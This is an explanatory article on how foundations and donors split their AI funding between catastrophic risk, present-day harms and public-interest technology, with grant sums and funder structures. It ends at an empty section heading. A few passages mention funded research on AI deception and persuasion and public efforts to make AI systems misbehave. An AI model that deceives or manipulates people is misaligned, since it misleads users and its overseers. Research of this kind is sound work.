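# How philanthropy divides its money between AI risk, present-day AI harms and public-interest technology

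## What are the three areas, and who funds them?

Foundations, wealthy individuals and funds that pool donors' money pay for much of the independent work on what artificial intelligence (AI) does to people now and may do later. Their grants support research, advocacy, training and policy advice, mostly at nonprofits and universities. AI companies employ their own safety researchers and governments employ their own regulators, but outsiders who want to study or criticise either usually need a grant, so the subjects that grantmakers choose matter a good deal.

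The money falls roughly into three areas. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or a comparable disaster. Near-term harms are those that deployed AI systems cause now, such as discrimination, surveillance, job loss, fraud and harm to children. Public-interest technology is work that makes technology serve the public, including technical expertise for government and civil society, digital rights, audits and publicly useful tools. Funders draw the boundaries between these areas differently.

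### A grant from each area

The largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk is Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco grantmaker. It was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and older grant records still use that name. *Navigating Transformative AI*, the page for its main AI fund, lists misuse, loss of control and "drastic societal change" as risks that many experts think could endanger human civilisation. "Transformative AI" means systems that could match or surpass human intelligence and "dramatically alter the course of ..." (Open Philanthropy, 2024).

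The fund pays for policy work and for technical research on making advanced AI systems trustworthy and controllable. It also pays for training, fellowships, events and new organisations to bring more people into the subject, work it calls capacity building and others call field-building. A separate funding line supports new projects that would matter most if transformative AI arrives soon. People in this area usually call their subject AI safety.

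A typical grant went to Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do. Good Ventures' *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)* records an award of $1,843,463 in May 2025. "General support" is money that an organisation may spend on anything it needs, rather than on a single project. Palisade studies the misuse of current systems as well as how advances in hacking, deception and persuasion could lead to catastrophe. The area therefore covers existing AI as well as future systems, and it differs from the other two areas in the size of the disaster that concerns the funder.

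Many donors in this area come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to find where money and work do the most good. Its members have long compared causes as different as malaria, factory farming and pandemics, and many concluded that AI should rank near the top.

Present-day harms are easier to illustrate. The Ford Foundation's *U.S. and International Strategy* cites biased algorithms that sent more police into communities of colour, and social media companies that enabled discriminatory advertising for housing, jobs and credit. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Putting the Public Interest in Front of Technology* adds algorithms that rated Black patients as needing less pain medication than white patients, and surveillance programmes that track undocumented immigrants.

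The Ford Foundation's grant to the Algorithmic Justice League, which researches and campaigns on bias in AI, is typical of the area. Ford's *Core support for the Algorithmic Justice League to conduct research* lists $710,144, approved in October 2025 and running to August 2027, for research and "creative science communication projects" about AI's harms. The formal grantee is Allied Media Projects, a name few people would connect with AI. Some grants in the area concern corporate power more than any particular faulty system. Ford's *General support for research on diagnosing the harms* lists $367,500, approved in November 2025, for a year's work by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, on concentrated power in the technology industry.

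Public-interest technology is modeled on public interest law, in which lawyers work for people and causes that couldn't otherwise afford them. The Ford Foundation defines public-interest technologists very broadly, including designers, legal experts, artists and activists as well as engineers, and says they sometimes question whether certain technologies should exist. A more concrete example is TechCongress, which places engineers and computer scientists in congressional offices. The Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists $450,000 of general support in 2026, over 40 months. According to TechCongress (2026), sixteen fellows arrived in Washington that January to help their offices with data privacy, online safety, cybersecurity and government digital services as well as AI.

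### Where the areas overlap

Grantmakers file grants under their own programmes, which rarely match anyone else's. Packard files TechCongress under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". The Hewlett Foundation, which gave it $250,000 in September 2024, uses the label "Legislative Branch". Ford Foundation's *Core support for TechCongress to run a congressional innovation fellows program* lists an earlier grant under "Technology". Searching the three foundations' records for technology grants by label alone would find only Ford's. TechCongress has also offered a one-time AI safety fellowship in federal agencies, with the Commerce and Energy departments among the possible hosts.

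Biosecurity, or protection against dangerous pathogens, raises the same classification problem within a single funder. SecureBio is a nonprofit that works to prevent catastrophic pandemics. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records a grant of $4 million over three years, awarded in November 2024 and filed under biosecurity. Four months later, Open Philanthropy awarded SecureBio $37,000, which *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* lists under AI risk. This grant paid for a study of how human experts perform as a team on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, so that researchers could compare AI systems with a team as well as individual virologists.

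The test has 322 questions and measures whether a model can give practical help with laboratory work on viruses. An AI safety fund supported its development, according to *Latest from the FMF*, a post by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. SecureBio's $4 million was general support, which can go to either AI or biosecurity work, so it is unclear how much of it should count as AI money. Open Philanthropy filed at least one grant under both biosecurity and AI risk, to support people at think tanks, in the Senate and in federal departments.

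Fraud is hard to place for a different reason. A team that measures how well a chatbot persuades people to hand over their savings is studying a present harm, so a funder of consumer protection could reasonably pay for the work. The same measurements would also help someone who worries that more capable systems will manipulate people on a large scale, a concern close to Palisade's interest in deception and persuasion. The applicant can describe the experiment either way, and the description probably determines which budget the money comes from.

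Coefficient, the biggest funder of work on catastrophic risk, is also offering money to address job loss, a near-term harm, through a programme on health and poverty. In 2026 it invited proposals on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI. Technion's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice for researchers at the Israeli university, lists as one example project a programme to help emerging economies withstand AI's disruption of their labour markets.

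### Oversight and "AI for good"

Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) warns applicants that the same call is not an "AI for good" call for new tools, models or applications aimed at specific health outcomes. The warning is useful because people often confuse two quite different activities.

"AI for good" funding supports useful applications, such as models that predict floods or search for new drugs. Technology oversight funding supports people who check AI systems and the rules that govern them. The MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* describes an oversight programme built around evaluation, auditing and accountability. The programme funds research on how to test AI systems, work to draft and enforce AI laws, and networks of practitioners who try to use AI responsibly where mistakes can have serious consequences.

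A hospital may want software to identify patients who need extra care. An application grant would pay a team to build the software. An oversight grant would pay someone to check whether it passes over Black patients, or a policy group to argue that the hospital must publish the results. Both funders could truthfully say they support AI in the public interest, but only the oversight grant gives anyone a reason to say the hospital shouldn't use the software.

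Press coverage blurs the distinction. The Star's 2023 news report *Foundations seek to advance AI for good* treats "technology for good" and "ethical AI" as one field, and mentions drug discovery alongside warnings about misinformation and lost office jobs. The Stanford Social Innovation Review article offers the question "good for who?" as a blunt test for any project that claims to do good.

Some work is hard to classify. The MacArthur Foundation also funds linguistic diversity in AI to extend the technology's benefits to more people, which is closer to applications than to auditing. Public-interest technology includes both kinds of work, since a publicly useful tool and an audit of someone else's tool each fit the definition.

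### The kinds of funder

Ford and MacArthur are endowed foundations, each funded by a fortune donated long ago. Ford began in 1936 with $25,000 from Edsel Ford, and most of its wealth came after he and his father Henry died in the 1940s. Ford Foundation's *How our endowment works* explains that the foundation takes no donations and that its only income is the returns on its investments. US tax law requires foundations to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. The trustees and staff decide where the money goes, within what the endowment earns, and no outside donor can cut it off.

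Coefficient Giving depends on living donors, who can change their minds. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving (2025) describes itself as both a funder and an adviser, which explains why the entry for Palisade on Good Ventures' website describes the grant as "recommended" by Open Philanthropy. Coefficient's staff investigate and choose grants, and Good Ventures pays for them. Other donors now use the same staff. In an interview with Stanford PACS (2026), a centre for the study of philanthropy, Tuna called Coefficient "an explicitly multidonor organization".

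A donor adviser guides other people's giving and has no fortune of its own. Longview Philanthropy offers research, recommendations and reports on results to people who give more than $1 million a year, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*. Clients can give directly to a recommended organisation, which leaves them the final say, or pay into one of Longview's own funds. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* describes a private fund for which Longview decides which grants to make. Advisers also need operating money, which can come from another funder. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)* records a grant of $15,162,840 towards Longview's operating costs.

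A pooled fund collects money from several donors and has one team make the grants. The Astralis Foundation, which works on AI safety in Europe and Asia, runs one with money from "well over a dozen donors", according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders in the field. Another, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, has about one full-time member of staff and looks for gaps that need filling quickly. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* (EA stands for effective altruism) typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 to individuals and new projects. Older foundations also pool money, for example in Humanity AI, the subject of the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

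In regranting, a funder lets someone else choose the recipients. Manifund, for example, runs a public platform on which individual regrantors decide what to support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises giving for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, for Moskovitz too, has around 40 "Speculators", each with roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to hand out between its main rounds. Organisations can also regrant. In September 2026 Coefficient passed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, along with a grant to support it. Regranting appeals to funders because it is fast and involves more people who might spot a good applicant, but the original donor knows less about where the money ends up.

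Another type of funder is a foundation that holds shares in an AI company. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth, for example, rises and falls with the value of its large stake in the developer of ChatGPT. Astralis, by contrast, refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees.

These types describe ways of handling money, and a single donor may use several. Moskovitz, for example, gives through both Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A dollar can also pass through two funders before anyone spends it on research, and each may list it as a grant. Manifund warns that its table has some repeats of this kind, such as Coefficient's money for BlueDot.

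### Pledged, committed, paid

Funders announce money at different stages, and the same gift can look larger or smaller depending on the stage. A pledge is a public promise to give a sum, often over several years, made before the funder has chosen any recipient. A commitment is money approved for a named recipient. A disbursement is money the recipient has received.

Suppose a foundation pledges $50 million over five years for work on AI. After a year it has approved grants to particular organisations worth $12 million of that (its commitments) and has sent them $4 million of the $12 million (its disbursements). Adding the three figures together would count the $4 million three times. The foundation still owes $8 million to organisations it has picked. The other $38 million has no recipient yet, and a change of strategy or a bad year on the stock market could shrink it.

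Funders don't keep to these definitions. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers launched a fund for AI safety, and Manifund described him as having "committed" €50 million over three to seven years. By the definitions above this was a pledge, because the fund was only then inviting applications.

Even a firm commitment may not belong entirely to the year it is listed under. Packard's $450,000 for TechCongress is listed under 2026 but covers 40 months, or about $135,000 a year. The Ford Foundation approved $800,000 for TechCongress in August 2019 and added $250,000 the following April, so its database now shows $1,050,000 with a 2019 approval date.

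Recommended grants can also fall through. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its evaluators' recommendations before all the grants are final, and warns in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) that some may never become grants if the paperwork proves too difficult. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the fund publicly withdrew a recommendation three days after announcing it, because of the intended recipient's public statements. He had already received a smaller grant from one of the Speculators.

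## How was the money divided before ChatGPT?

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, work on catastrophic AI risk had mostly different donors from work on near-term harms and public-interest technology. Wealthy technology founders, above all Elon Musk, Dustin Moskovitz and, briefly, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, funded the work on catastrophic risk. Older foundations funded much of the other work, with help from a few technology founders. The sums were small enough that one or two grants could substantially change a year's total.

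### Catastrophic risk, 2014 to 2019

In 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, did nearly all the work on AI safety. Together they spent $1.75 million, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017).

The first open competition for academics followed in 2015. Musk promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, after its conference that January, and the institute offered about $6 million of that in a first round. Kumar (2015) announced 37 winners from nearly 300 applicants in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. They would share about $7 million over up to three years, and the institute kept $4 million of Musk's gift for later.

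The extra money came from Open Philanthropy, which added $1,186,000 after reading the applications and deciding that $6 million would leave good ones unfunded. Musk's terms also required the institute to spend his money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, which made it hard to use the full amount if it funded any shorter projects. Open Philanthropy thought the small budgets had put some people off. The institute told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. This may partly explain why deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, was under-represented among the winners.

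The winning projects addressed more than catastrophic risk. MIRI received money to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values, while other teams worked on AI's economic effects, human control of weapons, and systems that could explain their decisions. A funder focused on near-term harms could have supported several of these projects.

Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant in March 2017, when it recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI would get $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work, but Open Philanthropy received no shares.

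Open Philanthropy justified the grant more by this partnership than by anything the money would buy. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work at the time aimed to advance the state of the art. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships on the grant page.

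In 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI, which worked only on safety, $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what it awarded OpenAI that year (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) puts total donations to OpenAI in its first four years at about $137 million, roughly a third of it from Musk.

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington that would focus first on AI and national security. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) argues that security officials often focused too heavily on technological superiority. A country could lead in AI and still suffer an accident, or end up in an arms race that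 tempted one side to strike first. Better advice might lead officials to take these risks seriously.

Open Philanthropy also had doubts about the grant. It feared that the centre might draw attention to AI too early and prompt harmful regulation, and it said it would have to reconsider its support if the founding director, Jason Matheny, left. Matheny had previously run the US intelligence community's research agency. Even with this grant, Open Philanthropy gave less each year to work on AI risk than to global health or scientific research.

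CSET also received money from the other stream. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2019) records a $2 million grant in November 2019 for two years of work on AI, cybersecurity and geopolitics.

### Two estimates of the total

Two estimates that are often compared put early spending on catastrophic risk at about $9 million in 2017 and about $40 million in 2019. Their methods were so different that the difference between the two figures is a poor guide to how much spending grew.

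The first estimate comes from an analysis AI Impacts published in February 2017. Its author added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. He counted money when the work took place rather than when a funder announced it. Where an organisation worked only partly on AI safety, he estimated the proportion. For companies, he guessed how much time researchers spent on safety and multiplied that by $300,000 a year. For Musk's competition, he assumed that the winners spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016 and 31% in 2017.

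Estimated spending on AI safety was $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016. About $1.15 million of the 2016 figure was a guess at the cost of safety researchers at two Google laboratories, which was company money and not philanthropy. The 2017 figure was only a forecast, published as $10.5 million but commonly quoted as $9 million. Most of the difference is probably a $1 million guess for the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation, that appears only in the charts of how the money was distributed.

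The 2019 figure comes from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), published by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice based on effective altruism. The article averages Open Philanthropy's grants for 2017 to 2019, with minor adjustments. It also guesses that other donors gave $30 million a year to long-term causes and to building the movement, and assigns part of that to AI. It calls the results "extremely rough estimates".

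Open Philanthropy's grants to OpenAI and Georgetown both fall within those three years. They total $85 million, or about $28 million a year, so if the author counted them in full, they make up most of his $40 million estimate. The earlier analysis counted only $450,000 for OpenAI in 2017, as the cost of its safety researchers. Spending on AI safety did grow between the two estimates, but part of the apparent fourfold rise comes from counting a general grant to an AI developer as safety money. The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* gave a range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020, which probably better reflects how uncertain the figure was.

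AI was still a minor cause within effective altruism. 80,000 Hours estimated that it received 10% of the movement's spending in 2019, compared with 44% for global health. Leading members surveyed at a 2020 meeting, which included many staff from organisations concerned with the long-term future, thought AI should get 28% of the movement's money and labour combined, about twice its share at the time. Given that support, some of the later growth in AI safety funding would probably have happened without ChatGPT.

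### Near-term harms and public-interest technology

The second stream began after groups that the Ford Foundation supported on internet policy told it in 2014 that, apart from money, they most needed technologists who could explain how the technology worked. Ford made its first grants specifically for public-interest technology in 2015, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Funders Set Out to Advance Public Interest Technology*. Ford also joined the MacArthur, Knight, Open Society and Mozilla foundations in a partnership called NetGain. Open Society Foundations lists five joint gifts from the partners totalling $1.25 million, about as much as Open Philanthropy had added to Musk's competition.

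The first large fund in this stream devoted to AI was the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund (or Initiative), which launched in January 2017 with $27 million, mostly in pledges. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) lists each donor's share. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, committed $10 million each. The Knight Foundation committed $5 million, and Hewlett and the investor Jim Pallotta $1 million each.

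The donors wanted social scientists, philosophers, lawyers and faith leaders to help shape a technology that already influenced which news people saw and whether they got a loan. They were concerned about bias, accountability and hidden decisions, and did not mention losing control of advanced systems. Two months later, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a single grant larger than the five donors' combined pledges.

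The fund's first $7.6 million went mainly to two universities. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* lists $5.9 million for the Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, both of which had seats on the board that distributed the money. Seven other organisations shared $1.7 million, an average of less than $250,000 each. AI Now used its grant to study bias, data collection and healthcare. Access Now, a digital rights group, worked on guidance for new European data protection rules, and Data & Society studied the unseen human labour in systems described as intelligent.

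Another of the seven was the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, which received money to bring legal and technical experts together on how to interpret AI systems. The 2017 estimate of AI safety spending also included the centre, so anyone adding the two streams together would have to decide which one it belonged to.

Ford's own programme was larger and broader. In 2019 its trustees took $50 million from reserves for a Public Interest Technology Catalyst Fund, to spend alongside other funders from 2020 to 2022. Ford Foundation's *Technology & Society* (2021) lists this fund, an annual technology budget of $14 million and 118 grantees. The programme covered broadband access, net neutrality and disinformation as well as surveillance and biased algorithms, and the report gives no separate figure for AI.

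The Ford Foundation supported a group of civil rights advocates and technologists who had written principles in 2014 for the use of data in decisions about people. Ford credits the group's work with changes including Google's ban on targeted ads for predatory payday loans, and city and state bans on facial recognition. This is a funder's account of its own grantees, and others campaigned for the same changes.

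Training was another large part of the plan. In 2019 Ford, Hewlett and the think tank New America started the Public Interest Technology University Network with 21 colleges and universities, according to Ford Foundation's *Higher education, philanthropy and public policy sectors unite in new push*. The first grants that year totaled $3.1 million, according to New America's *$3.1 Million Awarded to Grow Field of Public Interest Technology*. New America later announced a $3.6 million round for 24 universities. By July 2022 the network had 48 members and had received a total of $18 million, Inside Philanthropy reported.

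The network's projects included an online careers fair and clinics where students helped nonprofits defend themselves against cyberattacks. These projects had little to do with checking AI systems, though many of the students might later do that work, which was the network's purpose.

Grants for work on algorithmic bias appear to have grown after the racial justice protests of 2020. *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023), a report by the European AI & Society Fund, describes two pushes by US foundations, one around 2017 and the other after police killings of Black Americans set off the protests. Several foundations saw that AI could spread bias on a large scale and began to fund groups working on the problem. The fund, which was founded in 2020 to pool foundations' money, had expected this trend to continue, but by June 2023 it reported that the trend was already receding and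 that hardly any new funders had appeared.

The evidence for this rise and fall is an interview with one programme manager at the MacArthur Foundation. MacArthur had funded technology work for years, so its staff were well placed to notice a change. But the interview included no amounts, so it is unclear whether grants on bias doubled in 2020 or rose by a tenth.

### Cryptocurrency and the FTX Future Fund

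Groups working on catastrophic risk gained a new source of money in 2021, when cryptocurrency prices soared. An anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave MIRI $15.6 million, four times the three-year grant it had received from Open Philanthropy in 2017. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave MIRI another $4 million. The Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth about $665 million, more than anyone had ever spent on the subject.

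The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of effective altruism. The fund had awarded about $20 million for AI safety by June and, judging by its grants database, roughly $32 million by August. That was close to the $40 million estimated for the whole field in 2019. The fund accepted only about 4% of applications.

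The fund's grants varied widely in size. It gave $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit, to build Elicit, an AI research assistant. It gave $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, for theoretical work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Smaller grants included $490,000 for a programme that introduced students to AI safety, $250,000 for a survey of when AI might outperform people, and $30,000 for prizes at a computer vision conference.

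FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, nineteen days before ChatGPT appeared. The fund shut down that month, and its website and grants database later went offline. Many organisations that had received grants after 11 August had to return the money, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover recent payments for its creditors. A group could therefore owe money it had already spent.

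For this reason, the usual total stops in August. Even $32 million may be too high, because it counts awards, some of which the fund may not have paid before it collapsed.

### Which stream was larger in 2021 and 2022?

On a quick comparison for 2021, catastrophic risk appears to have received far more money. Open Philanthropy recommended $8 million for CSET that January and another $38.92 million in August. Together, the two grants to this one think tank were more than three times Ford's annual technology budget.

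The August grant, however, covered three years, so it came to about $13 million a year. Ford's Catalyst Fund added an average of nearly $17 million a year to the foundation's regular $14 million, so Ford alone had about $31 million a year for technology. Jenny Toomey, who led Ford's programme, told Inside Philanthropy that partner foundations had also made more than $150 million in complementary grants since 2020. If that figure is right, public-interest technology, broadly defined, probably received at least as much as AI safety in 2021, and perhaps a good deal more.

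Of the money given specifically for work on AI, catastrophic risk probably received the most. Open Philanthropy's two big grants of 2017 and 2019 totalled three times what the Ethics and Governance fund raised at its launch, and FTX awarded more for AI safety in half a year than the fund's launch total. But this comparison leaves out whatever Ford, MacArthur and others spent on AI within wider technology programmes, and nobody published a total for that.

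The $665 million gift complicates any count for 2021 because the Future of Life Institute had the money but had not yet passed most of it on to researchers or campaigners. If the whole gift is included, catastrophic risk received many times more than the other stream that year. Leaving it out gives a better idea of what people working on either subject had to spend.

Both streams were small compared with donations for computing and AI research in general. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Stephen Schwarzman, the head of the investment firm Blackstone, gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $350 million in 2018 for a new college of computing. That was almost thirteen times the amount the five donors had promised for AI ethics and governance the year before.

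## What changed in the two years after ChatGPT?

ChatGPT made AI a public and political issue within months. Many funders began to talk about AI differently, but their grants changed less. The three main AI safety funders that remained after FTX collapsed gave about as much in 2024 as in 2022. In November 2023 ten foundations announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, though some described it as money they were already spending.

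### AI safety grants from 2022 to 2024

The most useful yearly figures come from Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which draws on funders' grant databases. It was first posted in 2023 and updated in January 2025, and the 2022 figures below are from the original version. McAleese counted work on the risks of advanced AI and left out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. The Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, mostly makes small grants, with a median of about $25,000.

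| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73m | $46m | $63.6m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $7m | $30m | $13.2m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5m | $4.3m | $4m |
| Total for these three | $85m | $80m | $81m |
| FTX Future Fund (to August 2022) | $32m | none | none |

The total fell by almost a third in 2023 and had not recovered by the end of 2024, but it barely changed if FTX is excluded.

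Open Philanthropy's giving fell by $27 million in 2023, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rose by $23 million. Both changes partly reversed in 2024. The timing of grants probably explains some of this. Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant was $1.67 million, so a delay of a few weeks in approving sixteen such grants could account for the whole fall. Large multi-year grants, such as $11 million over five years for the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021, also distort the totals for single years. Open Philanthropy's 2024 figure is probably too low, because its public database omits some grants and it later reported a higher total.

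McAleese's total for 2024 is $111.2 million, but it includes sources the table leaves out. About $23 million of it came from the US National Science Foundation, OpenAI and the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum announced in October 2023. Open Philanthropy had put up $5 million of the $20 million the National Science Foundation planned to spend over two years, so the total may count some money twice.

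Much of the new money that arrived after ChatGPT came from companies and governments. In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, more than the three funders in the table gave that year.

Some people had expected philanthropy to grow much faster. One reader of McAleese's post predicted $189 million for 2024, including $80 million from Open Philanthropy and $30 million from the Future of Life Institute, which still had most of its huge cryptocurrency gift. McAleese later estimated the institute's grants that year at $5 million. (The prediction also included $50 million from AI companies and the British taskforce, which McAleese's 2024 table leaves out, so it was not quite as far off as it looks.)

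A shortage of staff held grants back too. In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra, the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on technical AI safety grants, said that all its AI teams were understaffed and could not assess every plausible application. Funders had many applications to read. Lightspeed Grants, a new fund that Jaan Tallinn largely paid for, received about 600 for its first round of $5 million.

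### Did AI take a larger share of giving?

AI safety's share of grants rose at the two smaller funds. It received about half of the $10 million that the Long-Term Future Fund granted in 2022 and roughly three quarters of the $5.4 million granted in 2024. The fund gave less to AI safety in 2024 than in 2022, but its other grants shrank much faster. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the share rose from around 40% of some $18 million to two thirds of $19.9 million. The increase there looks like a real change of priorities, and Tallinn's published priorities for 2023 also put more weight on AI governance.

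Open Philanthropy was slower to shift. It gave about $650 million to all causes in 2022 and planned to give about $700 million in 2023. If it kept to that plan, AI safety's share fell from around 11% to below 7%. In 2023 it said that its work on catastrophic risks had matured enough to absorb more money. In April 2023, GiveWell, which recommends global health charities and had relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, predicted that Open Philanthropy's support would drop from $251 million in 2023 to $102 million in 2024. Both statements made a move towards catastrophic risks look likely, though money withdrawn from GiveWell could also go to other global health work.

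How giving changed across effective altruism as a whole depends on which donors are counted. Among the movement's largest funders, giving for long-term risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, fell by about 13% between 2022 and 2024. Their giving to global health fell by 9% and to animal welfare by 23%. When researchers added more donors and advisers, such as Founders Pledge, they found that total giving had risen between 2023 and 2024. Nobody seems to have a consistent series for AI alone across all these funders, so any precise figure for its share of the movement's money would be a guess.

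Donors also changed the kind of work they supported. Campos and Schiff argue in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that after ChatGPT the field moved much of its attention from technical research to policy, and that Open Philanthropy rapidly expanded its policy grants. McAleese's lower figure for 2023 doesn't rule this out, since policy could have received a larger share of a smaller total. But Open Philanthropy had already funded policy work before ChatGPT, through its grants to CSET, the Georgetown think tank.

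### The $200 million announcement

Reports of new money for near-term harms and public-interest technology began in mid-2023. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023) describes an "uptick in grants", but most of its examples predate ChatGPT. The MacArthur, Ford and Rockefeller foundations and other funders had given $3.7 million to start a research institute that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021. The Kavli Foundation's two centres for scientific ethics also date from 2021. The largest clearly new item was the $30 million that the Knight Foundation announced in May 2023 for an institute for ethical technology at Georgetown University.

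A much larger figure appeared on 1 November 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris was in Britain for a summit on AI safety. Ten foundations had "collectively committed more than $200 million", according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023). The ten were Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Mozilla, Kapor, Heising-Simons, Omidyar Network, Open Society Foundations, Democracy Fund and the Wallace Global Fund. They would coordinate their giving around five aims:

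- protecting democracy and rights
- using AI for innovation in the public interest
- helping workers through the changes AI brings
- making AI companies more transparent and accountable
- supporting international rules

The foundations' announcements differed on whether the $200 million was already being invested. MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* says the foundations were "already investing" it, and Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* describes a group that "collectively have $200 million invested in this field". Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Joins Philanthropic Coalition, Vice President Harris to Support Public Interest AI* (2023) makes it sound like money still to come. It describes a coalition formed "to invest $200 million", whose members will concentrate on the five aims "in the coming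 years".

The joint announcement, Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*, gives no time period for the $200 million and no breakdown by member. It describes its examples as ongoing work that "builds on years of investment". Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* reported the same week that members had already begun making grants.

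The foundations had therefore probably approved or paid a good part of the $200 million before Harris spoke. Ford alone had about $31 million a year for technology between 2020 and 2022, so ten foundations could plausibly have reached $200 million within a few years on their existing budgets. Although the figure is a fair measure of how much they cared about the subject, it is a poor measure of how much ChatGPT changed their giving.

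The foundations don't appear to have published an account of who received the $200 million, though they promised to meet others in 2024 to take stock. More is known about the older Ethics and Governance of AI fund, whose donors promised $27 million in 2017. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that $26 million had arrived by 2022.

In July 2024 the Biden administration announced nearly $100 million for public-interest technology and for bringing technologists into government (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). The announcement attributes the commitments to organisations across "the technology ecosystem", so adding this sum to the $200 million could count some grants twice.

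Six of the ten foundations later joined Humanity AI, the $500 million coalition that the MacArthur Foundation announced in October 2025 in *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) covers the launch without mentioning the 2023 promise, which suggests that no one used the earlier figure as a benchmark.

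### Omidyar Network's money for generative AI

On 5 December 2023 one member of the group, Omidyar Network (2023), promised an initial $30 million for work on generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. That was three times what it had promised the Ethics and Governance fund in 2017. Omidyar counted the $30 million as part of the White House initiative, and Axios' *Philanthropists offer $30M for more inclusive AI* (2023) called it the first cash "out the door".

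Omidyar had commissioned focus groups that autumn to help choose its priorities. Participants thought immediate harms such as racial bias, deepfakes and misuse of intellectual property should come before existential risk, and Omidyar described its programme in the same terms.

It interpreted the subject broadly when choosing recipients. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public attempts to make AI systems misbehave, received money to expand its audits. The Collective Intelligence Project would hold assemblies where members of the public discussed how to govern AI. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, would help workers tell legislators how AI was affecting their jobs. Economic Security Project Action would work with a policy centre at Vanderbilt University on proposals for publicly owned alternatives to commercial AI.

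Some of this continued older work. AI Now, which had received money from the 2017 fund, would again study oversight and the power of technology companies. Omidyar also planned to put part of the $30 million into venture capital funds that would back companies using generative AI for medical diagnosis, chip design and car batteries. Omidyar did not publish the split between grants and investments, so the amount that went to independent oversight is known only to be less than $30 million.

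### European foundations were interested but slow

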